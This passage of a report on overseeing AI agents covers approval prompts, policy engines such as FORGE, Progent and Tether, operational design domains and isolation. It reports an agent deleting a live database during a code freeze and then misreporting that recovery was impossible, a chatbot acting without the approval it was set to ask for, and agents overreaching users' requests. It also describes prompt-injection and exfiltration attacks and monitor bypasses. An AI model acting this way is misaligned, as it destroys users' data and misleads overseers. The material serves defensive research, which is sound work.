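Reviewers made better decisions with the Ledger, but they spent twice as much time on each request as with the conventional prompt and rated the work much more demanding. At these speeds, reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take 3.3 hours with conventional prompts and 6.6 hours with the Ledger. Nobody made more than a dozen scored decisions, so the study can't show whether people would still read the screen carefully on their 50th decision.

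The even split between harmful and harmless requests also matters. When half the requests are harmful, volunteers soon learn to be suspicious, but someone who sees one harmful request in 500 may not. False alarms also matter more when harmful requests are rare. Reviewers with the Ledger refused about six more harmless requests in every 100 than those with the conventional prompt. If the same rates held for 500 invoices with one fraud among them, the Ledger would raise the chance of catching the fraud by 31 percentage points, but reviewers would also refuse about 29 more good invoices. That could still be worthwhile if a refusal only leads to a phone call.

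The Ledger depends on software that has to find the combined effect in the first place. A recorder logs what the agent actually does and ignores the agent's own account of it. When the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading sources *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the software passes on the ancestry *L* of every source:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

report.csv keeps its link to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. A file of totals computed from those rows would have the same link, so the monitor also has to consider how the agent derived the file. It then classes the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or, if records are missing, unknown.

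Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, without human reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless actions. When they let it block actions it labelled as violations or unknown by itself, the number of attack runs that caused harm fell from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless jobs.

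In that test, software with complete records stopped most of the harm without any human decision. When some records were missing, it flagged 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%, and blocking the unknown cases cut the share of harmless jobs completed to 77%. An invoice office that relies on email attachments and several suppliers' websites might well have such gaps. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

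### Understanding a request and approving it anyway

A clear description isn't always enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing the user's trip, went beyond what the user had asked for.

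People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching requests, which made up seven of the 18 they saw. That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, probably because they could understand every request, had no other work to do and saw overreach so often. Such different results show that people have no fixed catch rate that a firm could use in its calculations.

Some of the approvals weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Of the participants who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the researchers counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that call, these participants blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions. Reviewers and researchers can disagree about what an agent should be free to do, and counting every disagreement as a miss makes reviewers look less careful than they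 are.

For a second group, an automatic reviewer let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to people for approval, including all seven that overreached. This cut the number of prompts almost in half, but people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the first group did. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the case for asking less often, but it suggests that removing harmless requests won't by itself make people judge the remaining ones better.

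A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). They blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, and the adjusted gap between them and the group asked to approve every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had explicitly approved 133, so few went ahead under the rules alone.

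Yan's experiment can't show why this group approved more. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk. In 56 cases, someone was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it. Everyone reported a strong sense of control, whichever method they used, so a firm can't treat its approvers' confidence as evidence that approval is working.

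In that simulated day, "never" would have been the better rule for private information, since it would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know which actions would come up, and "ask" looks cautious, but it only postpones the decision to a moment when they may be in a hurry.

### Damage that review didn't prevent

Experiments can't show what goes wrong on people's own computers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. In 40% of the harms and attacks for which the extent of recovery was known, the loss could not be fully reversed.

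Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompts told the user too little. So in these reports, approval fatigue did more harm by leading people to switch approval off than by leading them to read prompts carelessly.

Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever is inside that file. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent asks to build a project and the user sees only a normal build command, but one of the project's outside components secretly reads the user's login key. A developer could inspect every component first, but that would take longer than doing the job by hand.

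People are more likely to report disasters than sessions where nothing went wrong or an approval prompt prevented harm. The collection therefore can't show how often review fails or how much harm it has prevented.

### Designing approval that people can use

Approval remains common despite these results. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They argue that people have to stay involved because a user's request often leaves out information that only the user has and that no model can supply, however capable. They also noted that none of the products let a model alone decide what was safe. Auto mode has since become the default, which weakens the second argument. It doesn't weaken the first, because most of auto mode's misses in March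 were wrong guesses about the user's consent.

Wang and colleagues found no design that combined strong protection with little effort for the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reached a similar conclusion from 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in late spring, it created an email draft without asking, even though they had set the tool to "Needs approval". They could prevent this only by withdrawing Claude's access to the tool.

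An AI system can ask for approval less often by asking only about risky actions. Wang and colleagues cite a research system that worked this way and stopped every targeted attack in its tests while losing only 2% of its usefulness. A system can also learn from a user's past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. A program that approved every Claude Code prompt would match users' decisions 97% of the time without blocking any harmful actions.

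People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives when the user is already thinking about the task, and covers many actions at once. The rejections show that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they catch harmful ones, since many of those users may only have wanted a different design.

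Approving a plan also doesn't make the agent follow it. In the auditor example, the plan to send summary totals would have been acceptable, and the problem began when the agent read the vendor's note. Plan approval also needs a way to detect when the agent departs from the plan, such as the Ledger's monitor or a second review when the work is done.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that allows such a final review. The agent works on a staged version of the user's files, and the originals don't change until the user has seen and accepted the combined result. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself in eight, and the other three were still awaiting the user's decision. Reading a secret can't be staged, so the system asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The invoice office's agent could similarly prepare the month's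 200 payments as one batch, and the manager could review the list, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, before any payment went to the bank.

However, a final review finds errors late. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm work at intermediate points, because an early error can force the agent to start again. For a long task, that favours a few checkpoints over a prompt at every step or a single review at the end.

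The evidence that reviewers need expertise is less direct. None of these experiments compared experts and beginners on the same requests, and Anthropic's professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Expertise clearly isn't enough when the job is tedious or the prompt hides the facts, but reviewers also need knowledge that a good screen can't supply. If the packaging supplier's letter about its new bank account is a forgery, the clerk who has dealt with that supplier for years is much more likely to notice than a manager who hasn't, particularly if the screen shows the old and new details side by side and the clerk has time to phone the supplier.

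That clerk will stay useful only with practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period each shift, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to operators from time to time as a well-established way to prevent complacency. Planting errors is riskier. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the computer. In one study, operators who made every decision themselves and also checked the computer did worse than they had without its help. A firm that plants forged invoices to measure its clerk's catch rate should plant only a few, and tell the clerk afterwards which ones they were.

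## Writing down the operating context and checking actions against it

Software such as Hossain and colleagues' monitor can stop harmful actions only if someone has written down what the agent may do and under what conditions. Engineers who automate cars have the most practice at writing this down, and engineers in other fields have begun to copy their operational design domains (ODDs).

### The operational design domain

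A car's operational design domain (ODD) typically lists the kinds of road, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic that its designers planned for. For example, it might cover only motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 km/h. The manufacturer tests the car under those conditions and makes safety claims only for them, since a good record on dry motorways is little evidence that the car will be safe on an icy village street.

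How often each condition occurs also matters. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's mix of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy would be 90.7%. Each result holds only for the mix of pictures used. The invoice agent's clean record over 2,400 payments has the same weakness, because only five went to new bank accounts.

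Wiesbrock's paper covers the statistical testing of AI systems in general and uses automatic trains as its detailed example. A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, defines the operational design domain (ODD) for railways. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom explain the ODD using a program that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts decided that the program should accept a photograph only if its brightness is within a set range, it is rotated by at most 30° either way, and the part is shifted by at most 5 millimetres. Ordinary software can check all three limits before the program judges the weld. The researchers want every AI system to have an ODD, but they say that railways don't yet use AI for safety-critical functions, where the strictest safety level allows roughly one dangerous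 failure in 100,000 years.

Banks need to limit what an agent does as well as where it works. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a document in which a bank claims that one particular agent is reliable within a stated scope:

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

Here *T* is the agent's level of autonomy, *O* its ODD, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and *C* the controls that contain it. The claim no longer applies once the agent operates outside any of these, and a new model, tool or password can also void it. Anyone can test the claim. For example, it fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its ODD. The proposal is a working draft, so nobody knows yet whether banks would find these documents useful.

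The most general version comes from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They describe an agent's ODD in five parts:

- the physical surroundings, such as obstacles
- what the sensors can detect
- the situation, such as the time of day and who is present
- who has authorised what
- social limits, such as privacy

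In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot's software blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is poorly lit, but the visit stays within the ODD as long as the robot drives slowly. The ODD can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy as conditions get worse, as well as switch it on or off.

Bensalem and colleagues check an agent in three stages. The first compares the plan with the user's instructions and the rules, the second checks that the world is within the ODD, and the third controls the actions as they happen. Each stage assumes that the one before it has done its job, so the chance that everything goes safely is

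P(safe) = P(plan) × P(domain | plan) × P(execution | plan, domain).

If each factor is 99%, the result is about 97%. The last 99% comes from tests inside the ODD. That figure is unknown outside the ODD, so every guarantee that depends on it is void once the system leaves. The argument comes from a position paper, and Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating these probabilities from an agent's real behaviour is still an open problem.

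### A specification for the invoice agent

A short ODD for the invoice office might look like this. The limits are invented, apart from the manager's €5,000 threshold.

| Item | Specification | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the invoice inbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier register | Machine |
| Tools | Look up records, email suppliers, send payments. No running programs and no changes to the register | Machine |
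| Payees | Only accounts that have been in the supplier register for 30 days | Machine |
| Genuine invoices | The firm ordered the goods and they arrived in good condition | Machine for the order and quantity, judgment for the condition |
| Amounts | Up to €5,000 per payment and €100,000 a month, one payment per invoice | Machine |
| Emails | Only to addresses in the register, with no promises or changes to terms | Machine for the address, judgment for the content |
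| Hours | Payments from 8:00 to 17:00 on working days, reading at any time | Machine |
| Measurable signs of leaving the context | A new currency, three refused actions in a row, mismatches on more than 10% of a day's invoices | Machine |
| Other signs of leaving the context | A request that is odd for this supplier | Judgment |
| Fallback | Hold all unsent payments, save the log and alert the clerk | Machine to stop, judgment to restart |

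The packaging supplier's €8,400 invoice breaks the rules on payees and amounts, so software would stop it without a model having to judge whether it looked suspicious. The manager could then approve it as an exception. Hours are restricted so that a clerk can spot a wrong payment and phone the bank, which nobody would do at 3 a.m.

Many of the lines that a machine can check are substitutes for conditions it can't check. For example, the firm wants to pay genuine suppliers, and it uses "in the register for 30 days" as a measurable substitute for "genuine". This works as long as the two usually occur together.

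### From a proposed action to a verdict

A policy engine is ordinary software that compares each proposed action with written rules. It is a type of reference monitor, the security term for a component that permits or refuses every request from untrusted software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the AI model itself as untrusted, as an operating system treats an unknown program. The monitor must then provide complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach the outside world without passing through it. If the invoice agent could run a program that contacted the bank directly, a check on its payment tool would achieve little.

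Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a policy engine called FORGE. For the €8,400 payment, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment, and the engine pauses it before it reaches the bank.
2. The engine collects facts about the action (tool, amount and payee), about the user the agent works for, and about every earlier message or result that may have influenced the action.
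3. It applies the rules to these facts. If any rule forbids the payment, the engine blocks it, even if another rule allows it.
4. If no rule forbids the payment and at least one allows it, the engine releases it. If no rule applies, the engine follows a default, which a careful firm would set to "refuse".
5. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In a customer-service test, the median decision took less than a millisecond. A fraudster's persuasive letter can't change the decision unless the rules rely on a model's output.

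### Rules on single actions and on their order

The simplest rules look at one action at a time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows or forbids each use of a tool according to its name and inputs. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to €5,000. The system blocks anything that matches no rule. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec, another rule language for agents, prevented unsafe behaviour in over 90% of the coding cases in its tests.

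Fixed rules can be too tight for an agent that discovers what it needs as it works. In Progent, a language model therefore writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes along the way. Ordinary software then compares the actions allowed before and after each change. If the new set of allowed actions lies inside the old one,

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If the change adds any permission, someone or something has to approve it. An email with hidden instructions might trick the model into proposing that the invoice agent may edit the supplier register, but the software would recognise this as a new permission. In one test, only 6% of changes added permissions, so a human approver would have had few requests to read.

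A rule on single actions can't require the agent to do things in a certain order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the example of a shop's customer-service agent that must identify a customer before it opens an order. Under a rival system that used a second model as a guard, the agent revealed an order's details to a customer it hadn't identified. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a record of past actions and converts the rules into logical formulas. While the model is composing its next action, a solver checks whether adding that action to the record would break a formula. If it would, the model has to produce a different action. In the invoice office, the same kind of rule could require a matching delivery record before any payment.

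*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) adds limits that an agent can use up, such as one payment per invoice. The system counts an attempt before the tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses up the allowance. This prevents the agent from paying twice when the bank's reply gets lost, though someone then has to find out whether the first payment went through. A rule can also name one trusted source for a value. For example, the firm could require the payee's account number to come from the supplier register, and the engine would reject a number the agent copied from an invoice.

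### Tracking where data came from

Other systems attach labels to data and pass them on, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did with the ancestry of files. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* combines both:

*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*).

When data from several sources is combined, the result carries the restrictions of every source. Trusted data combined with untrusted data is treated as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

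With language models, labels spread too fast, because once a model has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards may depend on that email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, deal with this by using two models. One plans and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text, which the software puts into sealed variables. The other has no tools, and it reads the text and extracts what the task needs. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, so hidden instructions in an invoice can't change its plan.

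CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return, so it suits a task such as "pay the amount on this invoice", but not "read the supplier's explanation and decide what to do". FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents, but then treats the planner as influenced by untrusted data and restricts what it may do next.

FORGE labels events instead of restricting what the model can read. One of its rules blocks an email if three conditions hold:

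deny(*a*) ← sends outside(*a*), tainted(*a*), has secret(*a*).

An action is tainted if it depends, directly or indirectly, on untrusted content. Rules like this let the engine allow an email that draws on a public document and block an identical-looking one that draws on a secret file.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) move the check earlier, to before the agent's code runs. The agent acts by writing small programs in a strict programming language, and a type checker rejects any program that could break the rules. For example, an agent that compiles a bibliography can sort and filter entries freely, but it can't save an entry it made up, because only entries from an approved database have the right type.

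### Verified engines

All of these systems work best when an action has a clear name and clear inputs, but a coding agent's command may run a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a command's effects rather than its name. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the files, records every request the command makes to the operating system, and holds back anything the command tries to send over the network. If the rules allow all of these effects, Tether applies the changes and releases the network traffic. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

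In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory into the report's file, and uploads the file again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file has inherited the inventory's label.

Tether is also a verified engine. Its rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so its designers could prove general statements about them. They proved seven statements that hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the machine. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many such sequences.

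### What the rules cost

Most of these results come from two kinds of test. AgentDojo has everyday tasks in banking, travel and office work, with attackers' instructions hidden in the material. The τ-bench tests simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent must follow a long company policy.

| System | Test | Safety result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
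| AgentSpec | Customer service, open models | Compliance rose from 37.8% to 82.3% | Rose from 25.5% to 37.4% for one model in the shop |
| Agent-C | Customer service, open models | Compliance rose from 37.8% to 100% | Rose from 25.5% to 53.3% for the same model |
| FORGE, checking each action's origins | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| FORGE, with FIDES's stricter rules | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.6% | Fell from 83.7% to 33.2% |
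| Tether | Recorded runs of coding agents | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Not measured, but it blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |

Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in their developers' own tests. Zhou and colleagues report that their typed programs complete more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL does.

Enforcement raised the number of completed tasks in customer service and often lowered it on AgentDojo. Kamath and colleagues count a customer service task as complete only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so an agent that is stopped from breaking a rule still has a chance to succeed. On a newer version of the test, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Many AgentDojo tasks require an agent to act on a message from outside. FIDES's rules forbid consequential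 actions after the agent reads such a message, so they block legitimate tasks as well as attacks.

Checking each action's origins also appears to reduce task completion less when attacks are common. In runs that contained an attack, the agent completed 72.5% of its tasks without FORGE and 63.8% with FORGE's origin-checking rules. That gap of 8.7 percentage points is smaller than the 21.2 points without attacks because a hijacked agent often fails at its real task too. A firm that rarely faces attacks therefore loses more completed tasks to this protection than it would expect from the runs with attacks. The FORGE and Progent tests on AgentDojo used GPT-4o, an old model, so the losses could be different today.

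When Shi and colleagues tested Progent, they approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Progent did less well on a second test, where 3.9% of attacks succeeded. This was mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions that fitted the user's task, so the model that wrote the rules allowed some of them. When the researchers wrote rules by hand in the same language, no attack succeeded.

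Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it could observe every action. That excludes work with databases and background programs, though stricter rules can block both. Sistla and colleagues also improved their rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so the rules may do worse on unfamiliar work. On the same runs, Anthropic's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's rules in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. The researchers work mostly at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, but their comparison supports the general point that a model given written rules applies them less consistently than an engine does.

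If attacks are rare, even a 4.7% false alarm rate means most interruptions are false alarms. With one attack in 1,000 runs, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stopped.

### Fewer questions for people

A blocked action doesn't have to end the task, because the engine can ask a person instead. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to policy engines for this reason. Those tests gave the protected agent no help and compared it with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need approval for every consequential action. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

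TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *k* approvals or fewer) ÷ (all tasks).

On the AgentDojo benchmark with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval. Adding simple data labels, which let it skip asking when an action clearly met the rules, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, the agent introduced in the same study, reached 59.1%. Prudentia does better because it has the rules when it plans and can choose actions that comply, whereas the earlier agents encountered a rule only when they broke it.

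Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of ten. With another model, o4-mini, this feature and Prudentia's better planning reduced the approvals across all completed tasks from 36.8 under FIDES to 19.2. The share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. But if the email contains a hidden instruction and the person vouches for it without noticing, the agent can act on that instruction with no further checks. The researchers assumed that people would catch such attacks, but when others measured how well people review requests, people often missed them.

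These rules also protect only against attacks. An agent that misreads €840 as €8,400 on a genuine invoice may not break any rule about where data came from. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not as a check on the agent's mistakes.

### Runtime assurance and shielding

Engineers of aircraft and industrial plants faced a similar problem before language models existed. They wanted to use controllers that performed well but were too complex to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a solution in the 1990s called the Simplex design. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to a simple, well-tested controller before the system reaches a state the simple one couldn't recover from.

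Suppose a complex autopilot is flying an aircraft towards a hill. The simple autopilot can climb over the hill from some positions and speeds but not from others. Call the set of states from which it can still keep the aircraft safe *R*. The monitor lets the complex autopilot take an action *u* in the current state *x* only if

*F*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*,

where *F*(*x*, *u*) contains every state that the action could lead to. If even one of them lies outside *R*, the simple autopilot takes over. Nobody has to understand the complex autopilot for this to work. But the engineers do have to know how the aircraft moves, how strong the wind can get and how long a switch takes, and the aircraft's instruments have to report its true position.

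Shielding applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Engineers use a safety rule and a model of which actions lead to which states to work out in advance which actions, in each state, leave the system able to stay safe from then on. The shield blocks or replaces all other actions. Some versions allow an action if its chance of leading to danger is low enough. Shielding doesn't need a complete second controller, but it assumes that engineers know how actions lead to danger. Bensalem and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't hold in the environments of language-model agents.

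The invoice office shows how these designs can be used and where they are limited. The simple controller could be a program that holds all payments and alerts the clerk. If the firm wants to keep enough in the bank for the month's wages, the monitor needs only the current balance, the wage bill and the size of the proposed payment. In this case *F* is a subtraction, and the design works very well.

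This approach works much less well against fraud. The monitor would have to determine whether the packaging supplier's new account belongs to the supplier, which is what the firm is trying to find out. Holding the payment can also do harm, because an unpaid supplier may stop delivering. The firm would have to choose the fallback that does the least damage in most cases, just as a car's designers have to decide where the car should stop.

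### A proof covers the rule as written

Suppose the firm proves that its engine never pays an account outside the supplier register. A fraudster then phones the clerk, posing as the packaging supplier, and persuades the clerk to update the register. A month later, the agent pays €4,900 to the fraudster. The proof is still correct, because the account was in the register. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the same weakness in their system, where a compromised directory can supply the wrong address while the engine follows its rule.

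Enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what people wanted, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as a general limit. For example, if nobody has written a rule that each invoice may be paid only once, no policy engine will enforce it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete rules.

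A proof also relies on assumptions about the surrounding software. Sistla and colleagues asked an AI agent to attack Tether, and 40% of its attempts against an early version succeeded. This was partly because the software that recorded each command's effects didn't track hard links, which give one file two names, so Tether labelled one name as secret and missed the other. The proofs hadn't revealed this fault because they assumed the recording was accurate. After three rounds of repairs, the success rate fell to zero. Fixed rules have the advantage that engineers can find the exact cause of a failure and remove it, whereas a model given a reworded instruction may fail again on a similar case.

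### Actions nobody thought of

No one can list everything an agent can do. Blocking any action that the rules don't mention deals with new tools, but not with new uses of permitted ones. Claude Code used to require approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed "ping" without approval, presumably because people normally use it to check whether another computer responds. A security researcher showed that hidden instructions could make the agent read a secret key and put it into the name of the computer it was checking. Looking up that name sent the key to the attacker.

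Tether's approach helps here, because the data leaves the machine whichever command sends it. Still, a permitted action can do harm through its content. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a harmful line, and no rule about files or networks will detect it. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on another need a reader who understands the content, so no formal engine could handle them. In the invoice office, an email that accepts a 20% price increase would pass the rules because it would go to an approved address at a permitted hour. A firm that wants to catch such emails needs a person or a model to read them, in addition to its rules.

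### Translating plain language into rules

Most firms write their policies in ordinary language, and few clerks can translate them into logical formulas, but language models can. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, using a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In the new system, one model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for permissions, and ordinary software checks them for errors and contradictions. Other models then compare the meaning of the Cedar rules with the original text.

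Mondl and colleagues applied the resulting rules to recorded runs. The rules blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under adversarial instructions tried to change a record, but also 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change one during ordinary work. They covered more of the policy than the hand-written rules but hardly distinguished hostile requests from normal ones.

These refusals may be less serious than they look, because the agents were recorded and couldn't respond to them. Two of the most common reasons for a refusal were that the agent hadn't restated who the patient was and that it hadn't obtained confirmation before changing the record. A live agent could have read the refusal, done what was missing and tried again. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks a live agent would complete under these rules, but they warn that developers may switch off protections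 that are too strict, as some users of Claude Code and Codex did with approval prompts.

Software can prove that two rules contradict each other, but it can't prove that a rule matches the meaning of the sentence it came from. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. If a model does this checking, the firm again depends on a model's judgment, but only once, before the agent starts work, when an expert has time to review the result.

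Editing a correct set of rules can introduce errors. Suppose the agent has two permissions, which the engine searches in order: one payment to the packaging supplier, then one payment to the printer. To make the rules more flexible, the clerk widens the first to cover either supplier. If the agent pays the printer first, the engine uses up the wider permission and leaves only the one for the printer. The agent then can't pay the packaging supplier, but it can pay the printer a second time, which the original rules forbade. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such edits and tried it on 51 examples. It approved all 21 edits that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that didn't. It doesn't test whether an edit is safe, so it would approve raising a limit to let the agent send a confidential report's summary twice instead of once.

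### When the context changes

Rules also become outdated when the firm's circumstances change, even if nobody edits them. Suppose the programmer wrote the payment limit as "5,000", without a currency, because every invoice was in euros. If the firm then buys a company in Kuwait whose suppliers bill in dinars, the agent could make payments worth well over €10,000.

The specification for the invoice office would catch this change, because it lists a new currency as a sign that the agent has left its context. Statistical checks can catch some changes that nobody listed, by comparing this month's invoices with those from when the firm tested the agent. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider this kind of detection feasible with existing methods. They think responding to a change is harder, because retraining a model and revising its ODD take a lot of time and money. A firm under pressure to pay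 its suppliers may be tempted to raise the alarm's threshold instead.

Some changes leave no trace in the data. A new law may forbid payments to a supplier whose invoices look the same as before, or fraudsters may learn that the firm never questions amounts below €5,000. Hsu and colleagues would give every claim about an agent an expiry date and a list of changes that would make it expire sooner. When a claim expires, someone who knows the business must reread the specification and check whether it still describes the firm's work. This also takes human judgment, but only a few times a year rather than for each of the firm's 200 monthly invoices.

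## Isolating a system so that it cannot leave its operating context

A specification also has to hold when the agent does something the developers didn't expect. Developers can tell an agent to stay within limits, or they can set up the computers around it so that it has no way out. An instruction works only if the agent understands and follows it. Isolation works without the agent's cooperation, as long as people build the boundary correctly.

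### A code freeze in words only

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. By Lemkin's public account, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and about as many companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, which he then recovered.

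The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent had access to the live database, and nothing outside the model stopped it from deleting the data. To enforce the freeze, a developer could have given the agent a test copy of the database and no access to the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. After that change, the same mistake would destroy only a test copy.

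In the invoice office, the finance manager could write "make no payments until Monday" in the agent's instructions or ask the bank to suspend the agent's access until Monday. Both would usually have the same result, but only the suspension would still block payments if the agent misread the instruction, lost track of it during a long job or followed a fraudster's email instead.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it is able to do. Training, instructions and automatic reviewers affect only what the agent tends to do. They can work well. In a test of prompt injection, single attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts. A real attacker can make that many attempts, for example by sending a firm 100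 fraudulent invoices.

### The layers of a boundary

A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Engineers reduce it with several layers of isolation, each removing some of that access.

File limits control which folders an agent can read or change. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files across the computer but change only those in the project folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can also be given read-only access to a folder, or permission to add and edit files but not delete them. The invoice agent could have read-only access to purchase orders and permission to add payment records but not delete old ones.

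Process isolation applies limits to a running program and every program it starts. This matters for coding agents because one command can launch a script that launches several more. Engineers often put the agent's programs in a container, which gives them their own files and hides the rest of the machine. An ordinary container still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a program can use a flaw in the kernel to escape the container.

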